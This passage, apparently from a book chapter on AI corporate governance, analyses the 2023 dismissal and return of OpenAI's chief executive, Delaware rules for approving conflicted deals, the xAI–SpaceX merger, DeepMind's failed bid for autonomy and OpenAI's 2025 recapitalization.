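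Much more detail emerged from Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission, which he lost in 2026. Toner testified that no single incident had caused the dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as describing a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. McCauley described repeated crises and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026), Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

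Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he regretted "the misunderstandings". The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had sworn that he had lied to or misled them, Altman said he did not know what they had testified but disagreed.

The four witnesses' accounts are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and the directors relied on what the two of them provided. Some of the evidence was first-hand, though. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, and Murati described her own dealings with Altman. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little financial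 reason to damage it.

The accounts conflict most over safety. WilmerHale found that the decision to dismiss Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But one of his alleged deceptions involved a safety procedure. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Sutskever's memo contained a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, although he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the board had reviewed that model. At the trial, 97.9 WEVE reported, Sutskever said that behaviour like Altman's would not help any ambitious project succeed, including building AGI safely.

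These accounts are compatible if the directors objected to Altman's lack of candour rather than to any particular model. A board that depends on its chief executive for information about safety has reason to worry if he is unreliable, even when every model so far has been safe. Schizer made this argument at the trial, saying that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one, the board could not accept his conduct even if the model proved harmless. His opinion assumed facts that Musk's lawyer still had to prove.

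### Why the board reversed its decision

Sutskever called the dismissal process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo named several people who could have confirmed or contradicted its claims, but he had not spoken to them and did not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he replied that it "didn't occur to me". He had not expected the employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

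The board made matters worse by appointing Murati interim chief executive without first making sure that she would stand by its decision to remove Altman. She had supplied much of the evidence, so the directors could reasonably have expected her to defend the decision. She supported it in private but was also talking to Altman about his return. During the crisis he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

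The directors who wanted Altman gone may have hurried because a long investigation could have lost them their majority. In October 2023, Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he and Altman had discussed her departure from the board and that he had at one point supported it. Without Toner, the directors who wanted Altman gone would have outnumbered Altman and Brockman by only three to two, and one new director loyal to Altman would have produced a tie. None of the testimony shows that this calculation drove the timing.

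*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts more weight on OpenAI's dependence on its employees and Microsoft. It calls them "superstakeholders", meaning groups that have a large share in a company's future profits and supply something it cannot do without. OpenAI could lose the skills needed to build its next model if employees left, and the computers if Microsoft withdrew them. Altman had said before the crisis that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

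The two groups were much stronger together. Employees threatening to leave would normally have had to find new jobs one by one, and many might have stayed. Microsoft's offer let them move as a group. It also let Microsoft keep the people it cared about if OpenAI collapsed. Nadella testified that he had wanted to "hang on to the band" and to prevent Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk.

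How far money motivated the employees is uncertain, and the chapter presents its account as partly speculative. The share sale gave them a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but many may simply have admired him or resented a decision that nobody would explain. Some may have signed the letter because their colleagues were signing. Even an employee who agreed with the board had reason to join them, because a company that lost 700 people could no longer do much. The letter is good evidence that the staff did not want OpenAI to collapse, but weaker evidence of what they thought about Altman's honesty.

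The company's structure also contributed, because it kept investors from electing directors but did not give the nonprofit its own computing power or a second team of researchers. The chapter suggests that the directors' distance from the business may also have left them with little idea how the staff and Microsoft would react. A board elected by investors might have been less willing to act against Altman, but it would probably have called Microsoft first.

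The directors could have held out only by letting OpenAI collapse. Executives told them that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her position had a basis in the nonprofit's purpose, which was to benefit humanity and did not require OpenAI to survive in all circumstances. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued similar work at a company not controlled by a nonprofit. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but he was sure that the board was not facing them.

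The board kept its legal power to choose the chief executive, but it could not make the staff work for anyone other than Altman. He said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. At the trial, he pointed out that the outgoing directors had technically dismissed him, rehired him and appointed their successors.

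### Amoral drift

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the problem goes well beyond one inexperienced board. In the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023, he drew on "amoral drift", an idea the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced in 2017 to describe how companies gradually abandon their social commitments under pressure to make money.

Hart and Zingales were writing about publicly traded companies. Suppose a company's stock sells for $100 a share, and a bidder offers $110 because it plans to drop some costly protections for the public. Someone who owns 100 shares would give up $1,000 by refusing. Their refusal would almost certainly not stop the takeover, so they may sell even if they would prefer the protections to stay. The directors can foresee this and may drop the protections themselves to raise the share price before a bidder arrives. Many directors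 also believe that the law requires them to maximise stockholders' value, so they may drop the protections even without a bidder.

Hart and Zingales's proposed remedies included an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI already had one, and nobody could have bought the company against the board's wishes. Hart and Zingales's original mechanism, the hostile takeover, therefore cannot explain what happened in 2023. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a revised version in which the pressure comes from employees and suppliers who hold a share in future profits. It predicts that Anthropic will face the same pressure, and doubts that being a public benefit corporation would have saved OpenAI's board.

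Tallarita argued that companies serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives, and that the profit motive will be hard to contain even with an inventive structure. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he allowed that a watertight design might be possible but thought nobody had found one yet.

The dismissal is an awkward example of drift. The directors said they had lost confidence in Altman's honesty, and a conventional board might dismiss a chief executive for the same reason, so this was not a straightforward contest between safety and profit. Drift is also gradual, and the episode lasted only four days. Later changes at OpenAI are better evidence. Rosie Campbell, who worked there on preparing for AGI, testified that the company had shifted from research towards products, and that it decided in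 2024 to dissolve her team. She also thought the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and a reorganisation can have other causes, but she described the kind of slow change that the theory predicts.

The crisis supports a narrower version of Tallarita's argument. Whatever the directors' reasons, people with a great deal of money at stake overturned the board's decision without having a vote. They could presumably have done the same if the board had stopped a profitable model for safety reasons.

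### Could a better-prepared board have won?

Another reading is that the directors could have avoided their mistakes. They could have hired outside lawyers to interview the witnesses named in Sutskever's memo, and then put the allegations to Altman. They could have found a successor who had seen the evidence and agreed to stay. They could then have briefed Nadella shortly before the announcement, reassured employees that the share sale would go ahead, and published enough detail for staff to judge the decision.

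Sutskever's testimony is the best evidence for this view. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand information should have prompted further investigation. Some of the board's opponents might also have been open to persuasion. Murati shared many of its concerns, and Shear asked for evidence rather than demanding Altman's return unconditionally. If even a few senior researchers had publicly defended the decision, other employees would have had less reason to assume the company was finished.

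Preparation would also have carried risks. Each additional interview would have made a leak more likely, and Altman could have used the time to rally the staff or appoint friendly directors. Giving Nadella notice would not have changed Microsoft's interest in keeping Altman's team together. The directors might also have investigated thoroughly and found the evidence too weak to justify dismissal.

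The board made almost no attempt to win anyone over, so better preparation would probably have improved its chances considerably. But most of the steps it could have taken would have worked by persuading employees and Microsoft to accept the decision. A board that needs their agreement can probably remove a chief executive they already distrust, but it would find it much harder to remove one who is making them rich, or to defend a safety decision that threatens the value of their shares.

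## How a change of corporate structure is approved

A merger, a conversion to another legal form or a rewritten charter usually needs the stockholders' approval as well as the board's, whereas four directors could dismiss Altman on their own. A regulator can sometimes block the change. Before the votes, a careful board also asks people with no stake in the outcome to examine the terms.

### The proposal and its conflicts

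The chief executive normally starts the process, with the company's lawyers and finance staff. They choose which alternatives to study, so the directors may never see a serious version of the ones management dislikes. The board can refuse to go further. Under Delaware law, stockholders cannot amend the charter or merge the company until the board has approved the proposal, so if they want a change that the board opposes, they first have to replace the directors.

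Directors and officers then have to disclose what they would gain. Suppose a chief executive owns 40% of an AI developer and 80% of a data-centre company, and proposes that the developer buy the data-centre company for cash. If the developer overpays by $10 billion, he gains $8 billion as a seller and loses $4 billion as a part-owner of the buyer, for a net gain of $4 billion. The developer's other stockholders lose $6 billion. Other conflicts are harder to see, such as a director's hope for a seat on the new board. If directors or stockholders approve the change without knowing the important facts, their approval gives little legal protection later.

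### The special committee and the valuation

When some directors have conflicts of interest, the board can hand the negotiation to a special committee of directors who do not. The committee hires its own lawyers and bankers, since the company's usual advisers hope for more work from the managers who proposed the deal. It also needs authority to reject the deal. If it can only negotiate the price, the other side knows that a deal will happen.

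Special committees sometimes refuse a deal. After Musk called a merger of SpaceX and Tesla a "good idea", both companies disclosed that they had formed special committees, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Betz later reported that the committees had failed to agree on terms and the companies had ended their talks.

Other committees have done little more than follow the formal steps. In 2004, the controlling stockholder of Southern Peru, a copper company, asked it to pay about $3.1 billion in stock for a Mexican mining business that the controller owned. Southern Peru's committee hired outside advisers but never seriously considered saying no. When its bankers first valued the business at far less, the committee looked for ways of comparing the two companies that would justify the price. A Delaware judge ruled in 2011 that the deal was unfair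 and ordered the controller to pay more than $2 billion, including interest.

Bankers usually value a company using forecasts of its future cash flow and the prices of similar companies. If they consider the terms reasonable, they may write a fairness opinion, a letter stating that the price is fair from a financial point of view. The range of reasonable prices for an AI developer is very wide. A profit of $100 billion in 2035 is worth about $42 billion in 2026 if investors require a return of 10% a year, but about $19 billion if they require 20%. Management normally supplies the forecasts, and bankers often earn much of their fee only if the deal closes. A fairness opinion is therefore weak evidence unless the committee has tested the forecasts and paid its bankers the same fee whatever they conclude.

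### What SB 21 changed

Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025) explains that until 2025, Delaware judges generally applied the entire fairness test to any deal in which a controlling stockholder received a benefit that the other stockholders did not share. A company could get the lenient business judgment rule only by following *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), which required approval from both an independent special committee and a majority of the other stockholders. In *Match Group* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that this condition applied to every kind of deal with a controller, including deals that left the other stockholders in place.

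SB 21, which Delaware's governor signed on March 25, 2025, made approval by either a board committee or a stockholder vote sufficient for most deals with a controlling stockholder. The committee must have at least two members, all of whom the board has judged disinterested, and the power to negotiate and reject the deal. Its members must act in good faith and without gross negligence. If the company relies on a stockholder vote instead, the deal must depend on the result, the voters must know the important facts, and nobody may coerce them. Both approvals are still necessary for a going-private deal, in which the controller buys out everyone else.

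The stockholder vote can be easier to win than it sounds, because SB 21 counts only votes cast. If a controller has 60 million of a company's 100 million votes and holders of half the other shares take part, just over 10 million votes are enough, or about a quarter of the shares the controller does not own.

A deal that meets these conditions is safe from damages and from a court order blocking it. A deal with neither approval can still qualify for this protection if it is fair to the corporation and its stockholders (*A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

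Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder in Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 soon after it became law. He was suing over Clearway's $117 million purchase of assets in a deal with its controlling stockholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. He argued that the legislature had unlawfully reduced the Court of Chancery's power to grant fair remedies and had wiped out stockholders' existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. SB 21 therefore covers older deals too, unless a suit over them was pending or complete by February 17, 2025.

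Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) credits the ruling with restoring predictability after decisions like *Match Group*. Predictability helps a board know in advance which procedure will protect it. But minority stockholders, who used to have two chances to stop an unfair deal, may now have only one. If the company chooses approval by a committee, their protection depends on directors whom the controller may have elected.

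SB 21 defines a controlling stockholder to include anyone with the right to choose a majority of the directors. On a plain reading, that would cover the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, although neither owns most of its company's stock. A deal that gave either of them something the other stockholders did not get would need one of these approvals, or proof of fairness, to be safe from a lawsuit.

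### The votes

After a committee recommends a deal, the full board votes on it. Approval normally requires a majority of the directors at the meeting, and directors with conflicts of interest often abstain. The next step depends on the legal form of the change.

To amend a Delaware company's charter, the board must first adopt a resolution declaring the amendment advisable. Holders of a majority of all outstanding votes must then approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. If the amendment would harm the powers, preferences or special rights of a class of shares, that class gets a separate vote, even if its shares ordinarily carry no vote. A small class can therefore block a change that all other stockholders support. But the Delaware Supreme Court interprets this right narrowly. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, it held that owners of nonvoting stock had no class vote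 on an amendment that protected officers from some lawsuits, because the right to bring those suits was not special to their class.

In a merger, both boards approve a written agreement, and then holders of a majority of the votes at each company must usually approve it. A buyer can often avoid a vote of its own stockholders by having a subsidiary make the purchase. In many cases, stockholders who oppose the merger can ask a court to determine the fair value of their shares and receive that amount in cash, but this does not stop the merger.

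A merger can also remove protections that would be hard to amend directly. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), preferred stockholders had a charter right to vote on changes that would harm them, but they could not vote on a change made through a merger because the clause did not mention mergers. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), another company's preferred stockholders kept their vote because their clause covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A charter clause that protects an AI developer's mission needs similar wording to cover mergers.

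An ordinary corporation usually becomes a PBC by amending its charter, and a PBC can become an ordinary corporation in the same way. When Delaware created the PBC in 2013, an existing company needed approval from 90% of each class of its stock to convert. The state lowered this in 2015 to two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock, which was also the threshold for leaving the form. In 2020 Delaware removed both thresholds, so a majority of the outstanding votes is now enough in either direction unless the charter requires more. It also abolished a special right that let stockholders who opposed a conversion make the company buy their shares.

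Lower thresholds make it easier both to adopt a public purpose and to abandon one. A proposal to drop public benefit corporation status with 60% of the votes in favour would have failed under the old rule but would pass now. The people the public benefit was supposed to help have no vote. A founder who wants the purpose to last can write a higher threshold into the charter or give a separate share class a veto.

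Some companies avoid a stockholder vote by choosing a different kind of deal. Groq, an AI chip company, agreed to a roughly $20 billion deal with Nvidia that two former Groq stockholders call a "reverse acqui-hire", in which the buyer takes the staff and technology but leaves the company behind. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* reported that the two sued Groq's directors in Delaware, alleging that the board had handed over the company's engineers and technology without a stockholder vote or a proper search for the best price. Delaware requires a vote before a company sells substantially all its assets, so the court will have to look at what Groq gave up as well as what the parties called the deal.

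### Regulators and closing

Even after the votes, a large merger may have to wait for federal antitrust review. The parties must generally notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of deals above a threshold of $133.9 million in 2026. Either agency can sue to block a merger that would reduce competition, but antitrust law gives them no general power to consider whether a merger would make AI less safe.

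At closing, the companies file the final documents with the state and exchange the money or stock. Until then, a party can usually withdraw if a condition in the agreement has not been met, for instance if a court has forbidden the deal. After closing, judges are reluctant to separate the combined businesses, so objectors can usually get only money. Someone who wants to preserve a company's mission therefore has to act before closing, because a payment to stockholders would not restore the mission.

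### Charitable assets

A charity's board has limited freedom to change what the charity does, because its assets remain tied to the purpose for which it holds them. *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977) concerned a Los Angeles nonprofit that leased out its hospital and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. A California appeals court held that running clinics alone would abandon the nonprofit's main purpose of running a hospital, even though the new plan was also charitable. A large grant programme therefore cannot automatically replace an AI nonprofit's mission to develop AI safely.

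A charity that sells its assets must receive fair value. Otherwise the buyer gets part of the charity's wealth for nothing. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, in 1993. It initially proposed to give little to charity in return. After pressure from officials and consumer groups, two new foundations received about $3 billion in 1996.

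Control is harder to value than shares. Suppose a charity owns 60% of a company worth $10 billion and agrees to give up control. Its shares are worth $6 billion at the market price. If an outside buyer would pay 25% more to control the company, the charity should ask for $7.5 billion. The charity may also value being able to refuse a dangerous product, and no market price measures the value of that power. Critics of OpenAI's conversion raised both problems.

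California law gives the state's attorney general a chance to intervene. Under the California Legislature's *Corporations Code section 5913*, a charity must give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of "all or substantially all of its assets" outside its normal activities. The section calls charities "public benefit corporations", a term that in Delaware means a for-profit company. The attorney general can waive the notice, but the California Attorney General's *Text of Proposed Regulations* would require a finding that the transaction poses no risk to the public interest and that giving notice would cost the charity more than the public would gain.

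Section 5913 requires a charity to give the attorney general twenty days' notice of a transaction, but not to get consent. If the charity will not agree to changes, the attorney general has to go to court to stop the transaction. A nonprofit hospital, by contrast, generally needs the attorney general's written consent before it sells. Twenty days is also a very short time to value an AI company, though the threat of a lawsuit can lead to a much longer review. In OpenAI's case, the talks took nearly a year.

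The phrase "substantially all" leaves another gap, because a charity could sell its assets gradually, or let its subsidiary issue so many new shares that the charity's stake becomes small, and argue that no single step required notice. An attorney general could still claim that the directors had breached their duties, but would first have to find out about the transactions.

### xAI

Elon Musk's xAI changed its structure three times in less than two years. It began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which is similar to a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year, and to publish a report.

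xAI dropped this status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounted from a CNBC report on state records. xAI was a private company, so it had no obligation to tell the public how its stockholders had voted. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed it among the AI companies that had chosen to be PBCs.

In March 2025 xAI merged with X, which Musk also controlled. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting $12 billion of debt. Mercer Capital's *All in the Family* questioned how the companies had reached these values and how independent their boards had been. It compared the merger with Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar energy company in which Musk was the largest stockholder. Tesla's board had not used a special committee, and its stockholders sued. Musk won at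 trial in 2022. The judge criticised his involvement in the process but found that Tesla had paid a fair price.

SpaceX bought xAI the following year, and the terms are public because SpaceX later filed them for its stock market listing. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) is dated Saturday, January 31, 2026, and set the closing for the following Monday. xAI's "sole director" approved the agreement. It does not name the director, but SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Musk as a director of xAI before the merger, so it was almost certainly him. Musk also signed for xAI as its president.

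SpaceX's directors approved the merger unanimously. One director, Antonio Gracias, runs Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary. The three leases total about $20.2 billion in payments, of which the subsidiary paid $885 million in 2025. SpaceX did not plan to adopt a written policy for reviewing such transactions until it listed its shares.

The merger needed a majority of the votes at each company and a separate majority of the votes attached to xAI's preferred stock. It did not require approval by stockholders independent of Musk. SpaceX's accounts treat the companies as having been under common control, so he could very probably provide the general majority at each company himself. Outside investors were most likely to object in the preferred vote. But more than a third of the preferred shares belonged to a series with extra votes,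 so its holders had a larger share of the preferred vote than of the preferred stock.

Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Employees and other individual workers could instead choose $75.46 in cash for each vested share. Together, the cash price and the exchange ratio imply a price of about $527 per SpaceX share. At $75.46, xAI's 3.19 billion outstanding shares were worth about $241 billion. Adding stock options and other awards brings the total close to the $250 billion that The Next Web (2026) gave as xAI's valuation.

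The arithmetic is consistent, but it does not show that the price was fair. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) noted that no investment bank had given a fairness opinion and that the companies had not consulted all their investors. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owns no SpaceX stock, argued that the departure of xAI's staff around the time of the deal should have prompted a review of its assets' value. Under Nevada law, xAI stockholders who had not consented could demand fair value in cash, but notice of this right could come as late as ten days after the merger took effect.

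The companies had business reasons for the structure. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) found that merging in two steps and keeping xAI as a separate subsidiary avoided the repayment of billions of dollars of debt, saved stockholders tax and protected SpaceX from xAI's legal liabilities. The companies could have had these benefits without leaving out independent approval.

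Federal antitrust review may not have applied either. Consilium Law pointed to an exemption for deals in which the same person controls both sides, which would apply if Musk counts as controlling both. Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Tesla, of which Musk owns only about 20%, did need clearance in March 2026 to convert its xAI investment into SpaceX stock.

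xAI was a Nevada corporation and SpaceX a Texas one, so SB 21 did not govern their merger. If xAI had been a Delaware corporation, its one-member board could not have formed the required committee of two, and the safe harbour would have depended on a vote of disinterested stockholders or proof that the deal was fair. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) cites the columnist Matt Levine's view that a similar merger of public companies would ordinarily involve a special committee, fairness opinions and detailed disclosure, and that "someone would probably own the shares, dislike the merger, and sue". The later talks between SpaceX and Tesla, which were both public by then, support his point about committees.

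xAI dropped its benefit-corporation status in 2024, before the two mergers. That decision probably mattered more for the company's public obligations than either merger, although it attracted far less attention.

### DeepMind

At xAI, the person who wanted the changes also controlled the votes, whereas DeepMind's managers wanted changes they did not have the votes to approve. The London AI laboratory had sold itself to Google in 2014, and Google had promised the founders an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on the board.

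DeepMind's managers later sought more independence from Google. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* story. A spinout would have made DeepMind a separate company, perhaps with Alphabet as one of several owners. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would instead review DeepMind's work.

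The proposal to make DeepMind independent failed at the first step. Alphabet owned all of DeepMind, so there were no other stockholders whose votes could have helped the managers. DeepMind was also not a charity, so no attorney general had a duty to protect its purpose. The business judgment rule would have given Alphabet's directors wide freedom to grant DeepMind independence, and they could probably have justified it as a way to keep valuable researchers or reduce the risks of AI, but nobody outside Alphabet could make them agree.

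DeepMind's founders had more bargaining power in 2014, when they could still refuse to sell. They could have asked for an enforceable contract that gave them their own directors, a veto over certain uses of the technology or a right to separate from Google later. The promise of an ethics board without such powers gave them little to rely on once Alphabet owned and funded the company. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, which ended the managers' long effort to gain autonomy.

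## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation

DeepMind's managers had no outside authority to appeal to, but OpenAI's directors had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could sue to protect the charitable purpose of the nonprofit that controlled the company. In December 2024 the board proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and end the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a different deal, in which investors received uncapped stock and the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors.

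In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company's lawyers argued that this was not a conversion because the nonprofit would remain a nonprofit. The nonprofit did remain one, but the business beneath it changed its legal form, and the nonprofit exchanged one kind of claim on the profits for another.

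### The plan to end nonprofit control

News of the plan broke in September 2024. According to Transformer, Altman had intended to remove the nonprofit's control and take billions of dollars in equity, although he reportedly received none. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, more than two months before the board made its proposal public.

OpenAI (2024) published the proposal on December 27. The new PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would swap its existing interest for shares, hire its own leaders and staff, and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the nonprofit would have had no more power over OpenAI than any other minority stockholder.

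The board's main reason for the conversion was the need to raise more money. In 2019 OpenAI had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and the board argued that investors willing to provide such sums needed "conventional equity", meaning ordinary stock with no cap on returns.

The board also complained that the existing structure did not let it directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. OpenAI had deliberately designed the structure that way. Its lawyers wrote in their letter that investors in the capped-profit company had received clear notice that the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

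By then the board was under financial pressure to restructure. According to the same letter, many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's structure, and the money it did raise depended on changing that structure soon. The lawyers named neither the investors nor the amounts, and they were writing to win approval for a deal. If their account was accurate, then before the board had settled on a plan, OpenAI had already raised money on terms that made it expensive for the board to refuse to restructure.

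Former employees objected quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, asked how the company would distribute voting rights. He also feared that having a well-funded nonprofit alongside the PBC would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company".

### Musk's offer for the nonprofit

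In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion in cash for all the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit. The board unanimously refused on February 14. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was "not for sale" and that Musk was trying to disrupt his competition (Metz, 2025). A lawyer for OpenAI wrote to Musk's side that the proposal was not in the best interests of the mission (Spectrum News 13, 2025). Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer* quotes another OpenAI lawyer as saying that a competitor had no business deciding what those interests were.

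A charity's directors have no duty to sell to the highest bidder. They can refuse an offer of any size if they think the sale would harm the charity's mission, and selling OpenAI to the owner of a rival plausibly would have harmed its mission.

Musk's offer was awkward for OpenAI's board because the board was then planning to give up the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain cited press reports that the nonprofit's proposed stake was worth about $30 billion in January 2025. Musk's group was offering more than three times as much for largely the same rights. The comparison is weaker because it was unclear whether Musk meant to pay. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a pretext and cited a report that he would withdraw it if OpenAI abandoned its for-profit plan. Even so, an attorney general checking whether the charity was getting fair value now had a much higher figure to ask about.

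The *Financial Times* reported the same month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers to defend against a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain highlighted this because such powers strengthen whoever sits on the nonprofit's board, including directors loyal mainly to the business.

After the board decided to leave the nonprofit in control, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's bid was irrelevant because nobody was selling control. This is only a partial answer, because the nonprofit was still giving up its right to all profits above the caps, which Musk's group would also have acquired.

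### The reversal of May 2025

Opposition grew in the spring. In April, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it, and that giving up control would breach directors' special duty to the public. On April 9, nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to value the nonprofit's assets and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI. In March, a federal judge hearing Musk's lawsuit had refused to block the conversion but had offered to bring the trial forward, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

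On May 5 the board announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Taylor attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). Jennings later claimed more of the credit for herself and Bonta, and the Delaware Department of Justice said the change resulted from their "engagement and prompting". Neither account includes what the officials told the board. But OpenAI's need for capital had not shrunk since December, so the directors had most likely come to doubt that the first plan would survive a legal challenge.

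At least one large investor accepted the reversal. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reported Altman's statement that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, still planned to invest up to $30 billion. Investors seem to have cared more about getting ordinary stock than about ending the nonprofit's control.

The board kept its decision to remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that the capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition does make profits above the caps less likely, but that also makes removing the caps less valuable to investors. Any who insisted on it presumably thought enormous profits were still possible. Simplicity is a better argument for removing the caps, because capped profit shares are hard to price and would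 be awkward to list on a stock exchange.

Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) cited reports that Microsoft was still negotiating with OpenAI after the announcement, and Jennings promised to check whether the nonprofit would keep "appropriate control" under the new plan.

### The closing

OpenAI and Microsoft reached a tentative agreement in September. Microsoft agreed to support the recapitalization and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, in return for longer access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13, and signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta's office dated October 27. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection on October 28, and the recapitalization closed the same day. Less than three weeks passed between the formal notice and the closing,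 so nearly all the bargaining must have come earlier.

The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously. Taylor defended them on the grounds that they simplified OpenAI's structure and gave the nonprofit a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He also said that the changes made after talks with the attorneys general had improved OpenAI. Meanwhile, the pressure to raise capital had grown much greater. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that on the day of the closing Altman put OpenAI's total financial obligations over the next few years at $1.4 trillion and called a stock market listing "the most likely path".

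### Stock, votes and the warrant

The parties valued OpenAI Group PBC at about $500 billion. That made the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake worth about $130 billion and Microsoft's roughly 27% stake worth about $135 billion.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz suspected that Microsoft's 27% stake after the conversion was too large. Microsoft had disclosed that it previously held 32.5%, before counting the effect of recent funding rounds, but it was unclear from the disclosure whether that figure already allowed for the nonprofit's interest. If it did not, giving the nonprofit 26% should have reduced Microsoft's share to about 24% (74% of 32.5%), and new investors should have reduced it further. If it did, new investors could explain the whole fall to 27%.

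The Foundation appoints and removes directors through Class N shares, which only it holds. Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote of all stockholders, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Based on ownership at closing, and assuming one vote per share, they would need about 90% of the votes outside the Foundation to remove a director it supported. They would need Microsoft's votes, because the remaining holders together owned only 47% of the stock. Removal would become easier if OpenAI issued more stock and the Foundation's percentage fell, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

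The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to obtain more shares later. It will receive these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price exceeds that target, the more shares the Foundation will receive. OpenAI described the extra equity as "significant" but did not disclose the formula.

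*Not For Private Gain* raised the concern that the warrant would encourage the Foundation to favour speed when the public needed caution. The 15-year term weakens that objection somewhat, because the payout depends on the share price at the end of the term, not on how soon the price passes the target. But the warrant still gives the Foundation a financial reason to want a very high share price, and its $130 billion of ordinary stock would do so even without the warrant.

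### The 20 concessions

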